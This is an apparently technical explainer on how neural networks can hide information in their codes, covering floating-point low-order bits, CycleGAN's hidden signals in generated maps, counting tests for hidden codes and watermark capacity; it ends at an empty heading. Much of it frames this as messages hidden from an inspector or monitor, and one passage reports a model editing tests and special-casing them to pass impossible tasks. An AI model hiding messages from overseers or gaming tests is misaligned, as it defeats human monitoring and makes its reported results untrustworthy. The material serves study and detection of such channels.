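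Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim in 2018. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reports that Saxe's team retrained the network with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network performed about as well and did not compress. Compression appeared only with functions that level off at both ends, as tanh does. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) reports that the original team replied that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and produced a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe's team tried two further estimators and still found no compression.

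Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the plotted curves could not show changes in mutual information, because the true value in such a tanh network is a constant 12 bits. When they made the bins narrower, the curves converged on that constant. The binned estimate tracks clustering. During training, the codes for inputs with the same label move closer together and fall into the same bins. To make mutual information meaningful, they added Gaussian noise to every neuron. A little noise barely affected performance. A network for handwritten digits made 50 errors without noise and 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but 2,200 with 0.5. In these noisy networks, mutual information sometimes fell during training, and its changes followed the degree of clustering.

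Lorenzen and colleagues instead rounded each neuron's output to one of 256 levels during training. The later layers received these rounded values, so they could compute the mutual information exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. Both camps were therefore partly right, and whether compression occurs depends on the network. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) also found no clear large-scale compression phase in a network with noisy layers, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

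Lorenzen and colleagues also reran the older method, using 30 bins, on a ReLU network. The estimated information about the label was higher in some layers than in earlier ones. The data processing inequality would rule this out if the binned layers formed a Markov chain, but they do not, because each layer is computed from the exact values of the previous layer, not the binned ones.

A falling curve in the information plane is therefore no evidence that a layer has discarded information about its input. The codes may only have moved closer together, in which case a receiver with fine enough resolution can still tell them apart. Rounding or noise in the running system does remove information, but mild rounding may remove very little. When Lorenzen and colleagues trained wider networks on handwritten digits with 256 levels per neuron, every layer except the last kept essentially all the information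 about the input.

### What a limited reader can extract

Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a chosen family V of predictors, for example all linear models. Let H_V(X | Z) be the smallest average surprise, log₂(1/probability), that any member of V achieves when it predicts X from Z, and let H_V(X) be the same without Z. The usable information is the difference:

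I_V(Z → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Z)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. Otherwise, processing can increase usable information. For example, let Z consist of two independent fair bits, a and b, and let X be 1 exactly when they differ. Z determines X, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But a predictor that can only convert a weighted sum of a and b into a probability does no better than chance, so the usable information is zero. If an earlier step also supplies the product ab, the predictor can compute a + b − 2ab, which equals X, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give decryption as a practical example.

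*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adopts usable information to compare the internal codes of different networks, partly because the Shannon version assumes that the component translating between two networks can be arbitrarily complex.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go on to separate the patterns that a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

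length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing time can learn. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that remains unpredictable. Random digits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a simple repeating pattern has little of either.

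Deterministic computation can raise both quantities. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. The Shannon entropy of the output is still at most k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to n. They also trained language models to predict the result of 48 updates to a row of 64 cells, where a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces periodic patterns. They made no progress with rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. With rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are deterministic, so none adds Shannon information to the starting row.

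These results do not contradict the data processing inequality, because they concern different quantities. Shannon's measure already counts everything a receiver could work out from the code, so the upper bound holds however much the receiver computes. A receiver may turn a four-bit code into pages of output, but it can produce only sixteen different outputs.

A small message can, however, give its receiver far more usable bits than it contains. Suppose the receiver already has an encrypted file of a million bytes, and the message is the 128-bit key. By Shannon's measure the key adds at most 128 bits, since a receiver with unlimited computing power could have tried every key, but a receiver with realistic computing power gains eight million bits of readable content. The guessing bound still applies, because a receiver that made up a key would be right with probability 1/2¹²⁸. But the bound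 does little to help a designer who allowed 128 bits on the assumption that they could reveal only a short secret.

Limits on computation are a bigger problem for tests that look for hidden information. A common test is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the code. If the probe succeeds on fresh data, the code contains the information, but if it fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot use, as when the weighted sum failed with a and b. Larger models fail in this way too. Finzi and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on eight updates of rule 30. It matched the theoretical optimum when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but stayed measurably short of the optimum when predicting the earlier row from the later one, so it was missing information that the later row contained.

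With enough data, a failed probe can still make a tester confident that no predictor in a sufficiently simple family can extract much information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for such a family, the error in estimating usable information from n samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The result does not extend to a receiver outside the family, such as a deep network trained together with the sender.

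## Low-order bits of floating-point numbers

In the toy case, the sender leaked sixteen extra binary digits by transmitting 11.18105 instead of 11. For a real network to do the same, its number format must have room for the extra digits, and training must produce a receiver sensitive enough to read them. Common formats often have enough room, but such a receiver is much harder to obtain.

### Sign, exponent and fraction

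Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent e that sets its size and a fraction f that supplies its digits:

value = ± 1.f × 2^e

The leading 1 takes up no memory, because every number has it except zero and some numbers very close to zero. Float32 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. In a format with M fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e − M) apart. For float32, the gap is about 0.0000001 between 1 and 2, and it doubles at each higher power of 2.

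The bfloat16 format has the same number of exponent bits as float32 but only 7 fraction bits, which gives it two or three significant decimal digits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defines two 8-bit formats. It recommends E4M3, which has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, for weights and activations. It recommends E5M2, which has 5 exponent bits and 2 fraction bits, for gradients, the slopes that guide training. For numbers between 8 and 16, such as 11.18105, the formats compare as follows.

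| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap from 8 to 16 | 11.18105 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 1/1,048,576 | 11.18105 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 1/128 | 11.1797 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1/16 | 11.1875 |
| E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Float32 keeps all sixteen extra digits, with room for four more. Bfloat16 keeps about four, and E4M3 none. E5M2 cannot even represent 11.

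A designer might choose the E4M3 format for a code that should only take whole numbers from 0 to 15, which would carry 4 bits. But a single E4M3 number can carry almost 8 bits, because only two of its 256 bit patterns stand for "not a number". The rest include negative numbers and fractions between the whole numbers below 8.

### Packing two values into one number

Suppose the sender is supposed to transmit a coarse value a, and there is also a second value b, at least 0 and less than 1, that would help the receiver. The sender can transmit

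z = a + 2⁻¹⁶ b

and the receiver can subtract a and multiply the remainder by 2¹⁶, which is 65,536. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.75, z is about 1.5000114. A display with four decimals shows 1.5000. The receiver is left with about 0.0000114 after the subtraction, and multiplying by 65,536 gives back 0.75.

If a lies between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the format can hold M − 16 − e bits of b. In float32, that is 7 bits when a is between 1 and 2. The first seven fraction bits can then hold a, the next nine are zero and the last seven hold b, so one float32 number contains two values, each with as many fraction bits as bfloat16 has. If a is between 8 and 16, only 4 bits of b fit, and if a is 128 or more, none do. All the smaller formats in the table round 1.5000114 to 1.5 and lose b.

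Packing also works in smaller formats if the sender scales b down less. With b multiplied by 2⁻⁴ instead of 2⁻¹⁶, a bfloat16 number between 1 and 2 can hold four bits of a and three of b. But b then changes the code by up to about 0.05, which a designer inspecting the numbers could notice.

### Why the second value is hard to read

The receiver normally gets only z and must compute a by rounding z to the nearest multiple of 1/128. The complete function from z to b climbs from 0 to almost 1 while z moves by 0.000015, a slope of 65,536, and it must return to 0 and repeat the climb at each of the 128 possible values of a. A receiver that gets a another way can skip the rounding, but it still has to multiply by 65,536.

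Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps and is poorly suited to finding such a function. Early in training, a receiver's output might change about as much as its input does. The full range of b then moves the output by only 0.000015, so using b would barely reduce the loss, and the gradient would do very little to make the receiver steeper. If the receiver were already steep, a single update to the sender that shifted z by 0.001, or 66 times the whole range of b, would make the receiver's reading meaningless. Exact rounding doesn't help either, because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide the updates.

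The same slope makes the code fragile, because the receiver also multiplies any disturbance by 65,536. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would make the receiver misread *a* only about one time in 10,000, but it would make *b* unrecoverable.

A sender can make the code more robust by hiding b less deeply. If it multiplies b by 2⁻⁷, b sits directly below the digits of a. Recovering b then takes a slope of only 128, and the nine unused bits below b absorb small errors. Training is more likely to find codes with smaller slopes like this one, such as the faint image signals described in the next section.

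### Possible in principle

Mathematicians have worked out in detail how a network could read digits this deep inside a number. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that a ReLU network can memorize N labelled examples with about √N weights, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the inputs are not too close together. For a million examples, that is on the order of a thousand weights, so each weight has to store information about many examples.

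Their network has three stages. The first maps every input to a point on a line. The second determines which of roughly √N groups the point belongs to and passes on three numbers: the point's position, a long integer whose binary digits list the positions of all the points in the group, and a second long integer whose digits list the points' labels. The third stage searches the list of positions for a match and outputs the corresponding label. The code between the last two stages therefore contains the data for a whole group in only three numbers.

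The third stage reads the digits with a triangle function built from ReLUs. The function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as the input goes from ½ to 1. Applying it i times in a row produces 2^(i−1) narrow triangles whose sides have slopes of 2^i and −2^i. The i-th binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 is 1 if the number lies on a falling side and 0 if it lies on a rising side. For example, the digits 1011 from the toy case form the binary fraction 0.1011, which is 0.6875. Shifted up very slightly to keep it off the corners, this number lies on a falling side after one application, then on a rising, a falling and a falling side, which gives 1, 0, 1 and 1. The slope doubles with every digit, so the sixteenth digit requires a slope of 65,536, the same as in the packing example.

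Vardi and colleagues also proved, with another counting argument, that such long numbers are unavoidable. A network with W weights of B bits each can compute only a limited number of different functions, so if W is much smaller than the number of examples, B has to be larger. In their construction, a million examples need weights of roughly 4,500 bits, ignoring constant factors, whereas a float32 weight has 32. They leave open whether gradient descent can find such solutions.

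Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, took the idea to its limit and fitted entire datasets with one adjustable number, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

Here x = 0, 1, 2 and so on selects a data point, and τ is the number of bits of precision per point. A simpler version of the method writes each data point as τ binary digits and joins them into one binary fraction α. Multiplying α by 2^(xτ) moves the digits of point x to just after the binary point, and discarding the whole-number part removes the points before it. The sine formula does the same with a smooth function. With suitable values of α, it produced drawings of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

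With 8-bit data, reading the third point means multiplying by 2¹⁶, as the receiver of z did. Float32 has enough precision for only about three such points. A thousand points need about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits, and Boué had to use special software to calculate with numbers that long. The formula also stores the points without compressing them or learning anything from them, and it cannot predict new ones. Boué presents it partly as a warning against judging a model's capacity by its number of parameters.

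### Placed by design

People can also write messages into low-order bits on purpose. *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* (Ivan, 2022) trained image classifiers by adjusting the individual bits of their weights. Each weight was a 32-bit integer, with one sign bit and 31 size bits, multiplied by a fixed scale, so the bit counts do not carry over exactly to float32 numbers. In a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, training only the sign bit and the two highest-order size bits was enough to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Training more than 17 bits gave a worse result.

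That left 29 bits per weight unused. Ivan filled them with random noise, passages from *Hamlet* or 29 complete networks with one-bit weights, and then trained the top three bits with these contents in place. None of the contents significantly affected accuracy over ten runs of each experiment. More than 90% of such a network can therefore hold an arbitrary message. A ResNet-18, like the one Ivan used, has about 11 million weights, enough to hold a message of about 40 megabytes. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier experiments with ten other types of model, in which between 19 and 27 bits of each 32-bit weight could change without harming performance.

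These messages are merely stored in the weights. No part of the ResNet decodes *Hamlet* or passes it to another part, and only a person who has the file and knows where to look can read it. The experiments show how much unused space a weight has, but not that one part of a network would learn to use that space to send information to another.

Ivan also examined networks trained in ordinary 32-bit floating point. After converting their weights to integers, he could overwrite the lowest six bits with any values without much effect on accuracy, so gradient descent had apparently stored nothing important there. This is only mild evidence against low-order messages arising on their own, because these were weights rather than activations, and there was no receiver that a message could have helped.

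### Found by optimization

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that an optimizer can exploit the details of a number format. The experiment used a network made only of linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add constants. In exact arithmetic, any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, so adding layers does not expand what the network can compute. Networks normally avoid this by applying a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers. The experiment instead relied on underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero.

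The smallest ordinary float32 number above zero is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Float32 also has "denormal" numbers that fill the gap between this number and zero, but the software in the experiment switched them off for most operations, so results that small became zero. The published code divides the values in the first hidden layer by 2¹²⁵. Values between −½ and ½ then become zero, while values outside that range survive. This acts as a nonlinear threshold between layers.

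Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, does not account for the threshold because it differentiates the formulas as written, and those are linear. OpenAI therefore used evolution strategies, which make many small random changes to the weights, run the network with each, and shift the weights towards the changes that worked best. Every run includes the underflow, so the search can exploit it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the linear network classified 92% of the test images correctly after training with backpropagation and 96.7% after training with evolution strategies. On the training images, the figures were 94% and more than 99%.

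The researchers expected the underflow, since they set the scale and chose the method to find out whether this could happen, but the optimizer found its own way of computing with it. The experiment demonstrates unplanned computation but not messaging, because the layers exchanged 512 numbers at a time with no bottleneck between them and no observer to hide anything from. The computation also relied on the smallest sizes a number can have, not the last digits of its fraction.

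*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that floating-point networks can exactly match the rounded output of any function for inputs between −1 and 1. Rounding makes this possible even when every layer would be linear in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* reports a similar result that also covers the gradients software computes for the network. Neither result implies that training would find these networks.

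No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown ordinary gradient training encoding a message in the low-order bits of activations, though researchers may not have looked very hard. Such encoding is unlikely to arise easily because of the steep slopes and because backpropagation ignores rounding. Designers can unintentionally remove the second obstacle when they round a system's codes during training, because they often replace the useless derivative of a step function with that of a straight line. Ivan's method used the same substitution to train individual bits by gradient descent.

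### Low precision and run-to-run differences

Many systems train in one number format and run in another. Converting a float32 code to bfloat16 removes the last 16 fraction bits, including every bit of b in the packing example. A receiver that depended on b would then perform worse. This happens only if the code itself is converted. Low-precision systems commonly keep some values in 16 or 32 bits, and a code among those values would keep its extra digits.

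A system that trains in low precision from the start never has these digits, but its code may still be large. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) explores training with 4-bit floating-point numbers, which have at most 16 states each, leaving little room to pack two values into one number. A code of 4,096 such numbers could still carry 16,384 bits, and a sender could hide information in some of the numbers instead of in the last digits of each.

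Ordinary computation also disturbs the low-order bits. Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on scheduling, the software routine and how many inputs the machine processes together (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). The same input can therefore give slightly different results from one run to the next. The differences are usually a few units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

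For a float32 code between 1 and 2, an error of up to ±4 units shifts the receiver's reading of b by up to 0.03. The receiver could still distinguish about 15 levels of b, so nearly 4 of the 7 hidden bits would survive. All 7 would survive if the sender scaled b by 2⁻⁷ instead. In bfloat16, an error of four units changes the code itself by 0.03, which is enough to alter digits that a person might read. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of a sum that depends on the order of addition in bfloat16 but not in float32. Using float32 to make a system's results more reproducible therefore also leaves room for more hidden digits and reduces the numerical error that interferes with them.

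Changing hardware can have larger effects. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test cases, gives the example of storing 1,000 in E4M3, a format whose largest value is 448. One convention stores it as 448 and another as "not a number", and the standard permits both. A code that relied on such values could work on one machine and fail on another.

Run-to-run differences in floating-point results do not put a guaranteed limit on how much information the channel can carry, because they can vanish if the machine happens to add the numbers in the same order every time. A designer who wants a guarantee has to deliberately round the code or add noise.

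## How CycleGAN hides photographs in maps

Ordinary training is unlikely to put a message in the last digits of a floating-point number, but it readily produces hidden codes that need less precision. The best-known example is CycleGAN, an image translator that learned to store aerial photographs in the maps it drew from them. No one designed this code, which came from a loss term meant to make the maps accurate.

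### Two translators and two discriminators

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched examples. For instance, it can learn from aerial photographs and maps without being told which map belongs to which photograph. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Each is trained against a discriminator. F's discriminator learns to distinguish real maps from F's maps, and F's loss falls when the discriminator classifies F's maps as real. G is trained the same way on photographs.

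The discriminators check only whether an image looks real, so F could satisfy them by drawing a realistic map of somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle loss, which translates every image there and back and penalises the difference. For photographs x and maps y it is

average of |G(F(x)) − x| + average of |F(G(y)) − y|

CycleGAN's designers gave the cycle loss ten times the weight of the discriminators' terms. When they removed it in an experiment with street scenes, the translator produced the same output for every photograph. Researchers still use this loss, for example to synthesise magnetic resonance images of the brain from CT scans in *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026).

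When CycleGAN turns a photograph into a map and back, the map is a bottleneck because G has nothing else from which to rebuild the photograph. The cycle loss should therefore push F to draw the right roads and buildings. But a street map leaves out roof colours and tree positions, so even a perfect map should not be enough to rebuild the photograph. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions were still often close to the originals, including on new images, but did not explain why.

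### Black dots on a white roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. They then gave it a photograph that was not in the training data. CycleGAN turned the photograph into a map, then turned the map back into a photograph nearly identical to the original. A white roof in the original had a pattern of black dots. The same area of the map looked solid grey, but the reconstruction had every dot in its place. They saw the effect with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

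When they zoomed in, they saw that the grey area varied from pixel to pixel. They made the variation easier to see with adaptive histogram equalization, which stretches the contrast separately in each small neighbourhood. A fine texture appeared, even in parts of the generated map that had looked empty. A real map did not show this texture after the same treatment.

The contrast test shows that F adds a texture. To test whether G uses it, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed, averaged over 50 photographs. The change was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which changes little between neighbouring pixels, had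 much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph therefore seems to be in a faint, fine-grained signal, with comparatively little in the broad shapes that a person would read.

Three levels out of 256 is about 1% of the brightness range, so a receiver might need to amplify the signal about a hundredfold. That is far less than the factor of 65,536 in the packing example, and gradient descent can learn it. The number of bits such a faint signal can carry over a whole image has to be calculated separately.

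### Adding two trees

Chu and colleagues also tested how the code represents objects. They took a photograph x with a grass field and made two copies, each with a tree pasted in a different place. They translated all three into maps and subtracted the original photograph's map from each of the other two, which gave two faint patterns, Δ₁ and Δ₂, each representing one tree. The pattern they examined spread far beyond its tree's location, so the code does not simply store each detail where it appears in the photograph.

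They then added both patterns to the original map. G had never received this combination, but its photograph contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts. This is what one would expect if the patterns are small enough for G to respond almost linearly:

G(F(x) + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ G(F(x)) + JΔ₁ + JΔ₂

Here J is the matrix of G's partial derivatives at the original map. Scaling either pattern also changed the output roughly in proportion.

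A pattern that produces a tree on one map may not produce one on another. When Chu and colleagues added such a pattern to the map of an entirely different place, a tree did not always appear, and the photograph sometimes contained artefacts. This is consistent with the formula, because J depends on the map. An inspector therefore could not rely on a list of hidden patterns from one map to read another.

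### An attack that the receiver assists

The last experiment left F out altogether. Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph x* and an unrelated map, and used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels so as to minimise

‖G(y) − x*‖

where y is the adjusted map. A faint change to virtually any starting map was enough to make G output the chosen photograph, and the altered map looked the same as before. Such inputs are known as adversarial examples: small, deliberately computed changes that make a network produce an output of the attacker's choice. Most earlier work had used them to make classifiers mislabel images.

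Chu and colleagues interpret CycleGAN's training as a continual attack of this kind. Training adjusts F to minimise the cycle loss ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, which is the attacker's objective with the original photograph as the target. The researchers argue that training will push F towards adversarial maps because gradient descent can find them. That does not quite follow, because an attacker searches for a new pattern for each image, while F has to learn a rule that produces one for any photograph, and a network might be unable to learn such a rule. The reconstructions of new photographs show that F did learn one.

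Unlike the target of an ordinary attack, G is also trained, and the same loss rewards it for reading F's signal. Chu and colleagues found that as training went on, a smaller change was enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, which they took as a sign of cooperation. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in machine learning, call this collusion. The outcome does resemble collusion, but a shared loss is enough to produce it. *Image Disentanglement and Uncooperative Re-Entanglement for High-Fidelity Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) makes the same diagnosis and uses "uncooperative" training to stop the two networks from cheating.

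A simple contrast filter reveals the extra texture, but the map discriminator does not catch it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that the discriminator's task is too hard because it never receives a real and a generated map of the same place. It has to learn what all real maps have in common, and it can miss a signal of a few brightness levels.

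Bashkirova and colleagues also show that the hidden code can keep the cycle loss low even when the visible translation is wrong. They trained CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving game into label maps, in which each colour stands for a type of object. In one frame, the network labelled a car partly as building and partly as tree, but still reconstructed the car perfectly.

### Counting the photographs that share a map

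The dots on the roof suggest a test for hidden information that requires no image analysis. If maps carried only their legible content, many different photographs would share the same map, and G would have to return the same photograph for all of them. If G instead returns a different, matching photograph for each, the maps must contain a hidden code, because G has no other input.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in the opposite direction, in which a network turned maps with place names into satellite images and back. The satellite images looked normal, with no writing on them, but the reconstructed maps had the correct town names. According to the paper, a network can reconstruct features that have no counterpart in the other kind of image only by hiding the information.

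To state the test as an inequality, let X be the photograph, Z the whole code and L its legible content. Suppose that M photographs are equally likely given L, and that the receiver identifies the right one with probability p. Fano's inequality, in the standard form that Scarlett and Cevher (2019) give in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, sets a minimum error rate:

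1 − p ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

Here I is the information that the receiver's answer holds about the photograph. By the data processing inequality, this cannot exceed what the code adds to its legible content, so

I(X; Z | L) ≥ p log₂ M − 1

Suppose a roof has 20 spots, each equally likely to have a black dot or not. There are then M = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible roofs, and a map with no hidden signal shows them all as the same grey. A receiver with only this map would get the full pattern right about once in a million attempts. If the real receiver gets it right 90% of the time, the code must carry at least 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 bits outside its legible content.

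The same argument applies to CycleGAN's loss, although it measures average error instead of exact matches. Let D be the smallest average loss that any receiver could achieve from L alone. If the measured loss is below D, the code is not honest. If an empty spot counts as 0 and a dot as 1, every guess between 0 and 1 has an expected error of 0.5, so D is 0.5 per spot. Reducing the error to 0.05 requires at least 1 − h(0.05) = 0.71 bits per spot, or about 14 bits for 20 spots, where h(0.05) is the entropy of an event with a 5% chance.

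A perfect reconstruction requires the code to determine the photograph completely. *ALICE* (2017) shows that the conditional entropy H(X | Z) is zero when cycle consistency holds. Giving G a random input so that it can draw a different plausible photograph each time does not remove this requirement. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) explains that the cycle loss then pushes G to ignore the random input, because every output has to match the same original.

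The same reasoning applies to tasks other than reconstruction. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. A program that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass is evidence of a violation. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. Its methods included editing the tests and writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, so a pass alone doesn't show which method the model used. Similarly, a suspiciously low loss doesn't show how the information reached a receiver that has inputs besides the code, because it may have come through those inputs.

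### When a low loss proves nothing

The counting test is reliable only if the tasks are in fact impossible. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of one set of altered tasks because the original solution, or an unchanged program, still passed. A year later, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 such tasks, and 66 of 348 in a second set, because the altered test files were broken.

For reconstructions, M should include only the photographs that remain plausible to a receiver that has learned what photographs usually look like. The easiest mistake is to count predictable details as if they could vary freely. If roofs came in just four equally common dot patterns, a 90% success rate would demonstrate 0.8 hidden bits instead of 17. If 90% of roofs had the same pattern, the receiver could reach 90% by always drawing it, with no hidden code. Correctly reconstructing the texture of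 grass is therefore weak evidence of a hidden code, while reconstructing the name of a town or the position of a particular tree is much stronger evidence.

The loss may also barely change when the details in question are missing. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels. If each dot on the roof covers four pixels and half the spots have a dot, a receiver that leaves out every dot gets 40 pixels wrong, which adds only 0.0006 to an average error measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester therefore has to measure the error on the dots separately.

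A receiver can also reconstruct a photograph by memorising its training data. Zhu and colleagues trained on 1,096 images from in and around New York City. About ten bits are enough to identify one of them, and the visible street layout easily provides that many. A receiver that had stored the photographs in its weights could then reproduce every dot from a map with no hidden signal. Only tests on new images can rule this out. Zhu and colleagues split their training and test images by latitude, with a buffer between them so that no training pixel appeared in the test set. Chu and colleagues also used a photograph that was not in the training data.

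Finally, the tester needs a definition of legible content that a program can apply. Bashkirova and colleagues changed every pixel of a generated map to the nearest colour in the palette of real maps, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On Google Maps data, the error rose by 21.8 for CycleGAN and by 19.6 and 21.4 for two other translators trained with a cycle loss. The rise shows that these receivers relied on slight deviations from the palette. It does not give the value of D, because a receiver trained on the cleaned maps might make smaller errors.

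The counting test can also miss a hidden code. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose and setting. Each image has one correct counterpart, so a translation without a hidden code could in principle allow a perfect reconstruction, and a low loss would not suggest that a code exists. But slight noise damaged the reconstructions about six times as much as it did after training with added noise, which Bashkirova and colleagues interpret as a sign of a hidden code. This is weaker evidence than the return of a missing detail, because a network can be sensitive to noise for other reasons.

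## How many bits an imperceptible image change can carry

Noise of about three brightness levels destroyed the code in CycleGAN's maps, so the code must be faint. A faint signal can still carry a lot of information if it covers a whole image. Most research on how much it can carry comes from watermarking, which hides a message in an image, usually to record where the image came from.

### Limiting the size of the change

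The usual measure of such a change is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For images whose values run from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original values and the changed ones. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Requiring at least 42 dB limits the MSE to 4.1, so a typical value can move by about two levels. Watermark designers commonly treat changes above 40 dB as close to invisible.

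PSNR is only a rough guide to what people see because it depends on an average. In a 256 by 256 colour image at 42 dB, a sender could turn a two-by-two square of black pixels white if it changed nothing else. *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026) reports that watermarks with a PSNR above 36 dB left noticeable traces in some images under magnification. Weakening the watermark raised the PSNR above 40 dB but made the message harder to read.

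### Counting the images near the original

Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, turned the PSNR limit into a bound on bits. A 256 by 256 colour image has three values for each of its 65,536 pixels, or 196,608 in all. These values are the coordinates of a point on a grid with 196,608 dimensions. Every message needs an image of its own, so there cannot be more messages than grid points close enough to the original, known as the cover image. A minimum PSNR amounts to a maximum straight-line distance from the cover, so the allowed points fill a ball. For n values, its radius is

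255 × √n × 10^(−PSNR/20)

which is about 898 at 42 dB.

Neighbouring grid points are one unit apart, so the number of points is roughly the volume of the ball. In this many dimensions, the logarithm of the volume is close to

(n/2) log₂(2πe × MSE)

This works out to 3.06 bits per value, or about 602,000 bits. The bound is again log₂ N, where N is now the number of nearby images. The calculation assumes a plain mid-grey cover. If every value in the cover were 0 or 255, each could move in only one direction, and the bound would fall by up to one bit per value, to about 406,000 bits.

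A simple code that Petrov and colleagues designed by hand gets three quarters of the way to the grey-image bound. It changes each value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Even if every value moves by 2, the MSE is 4, just inside the limit of 4.1. A choice between five levels carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so the whole image carries

196,608 × log₂ 5 = 456,509 bits

The sender writes the message as a number in base 5 and uses each digit to set one value. The receiver subtracts the grey and reads the digits back. Three pixels have nine values, which allow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations, enough to carry the 20-digit binary number in the toy case.

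With an ordinary photograph, the receiver can decode the message without knowing the original values. The sender can move each value to the nearest one that leaves the right remainder after division by 5, and the receiver reads the remainders. Each move takes at most two steps, unless the value is close to 0 or 255. Petrov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by estimating how many different photographs there could be. A compressor with the 10,240-bit grid of codebook entries described earlier can represent at most 2^10,240 of them, so they estimate that avoiding confusion between covers reduces capacity by no more than 10,240 bits.

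These figures are for changes that people are unlikely to see but that a program may still detect. For example, the hand-made code would turn a plain grey image into a speckled one, which any program that counted the colours would detect. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) cites a much stricter limit for senders who want to avoid statistical detection. If the total statistical difference from unmarked images has to stay constant, the length of the message can grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, so an image with four times as many pixels can carry only twice as many bits.

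### What trained networks achieve

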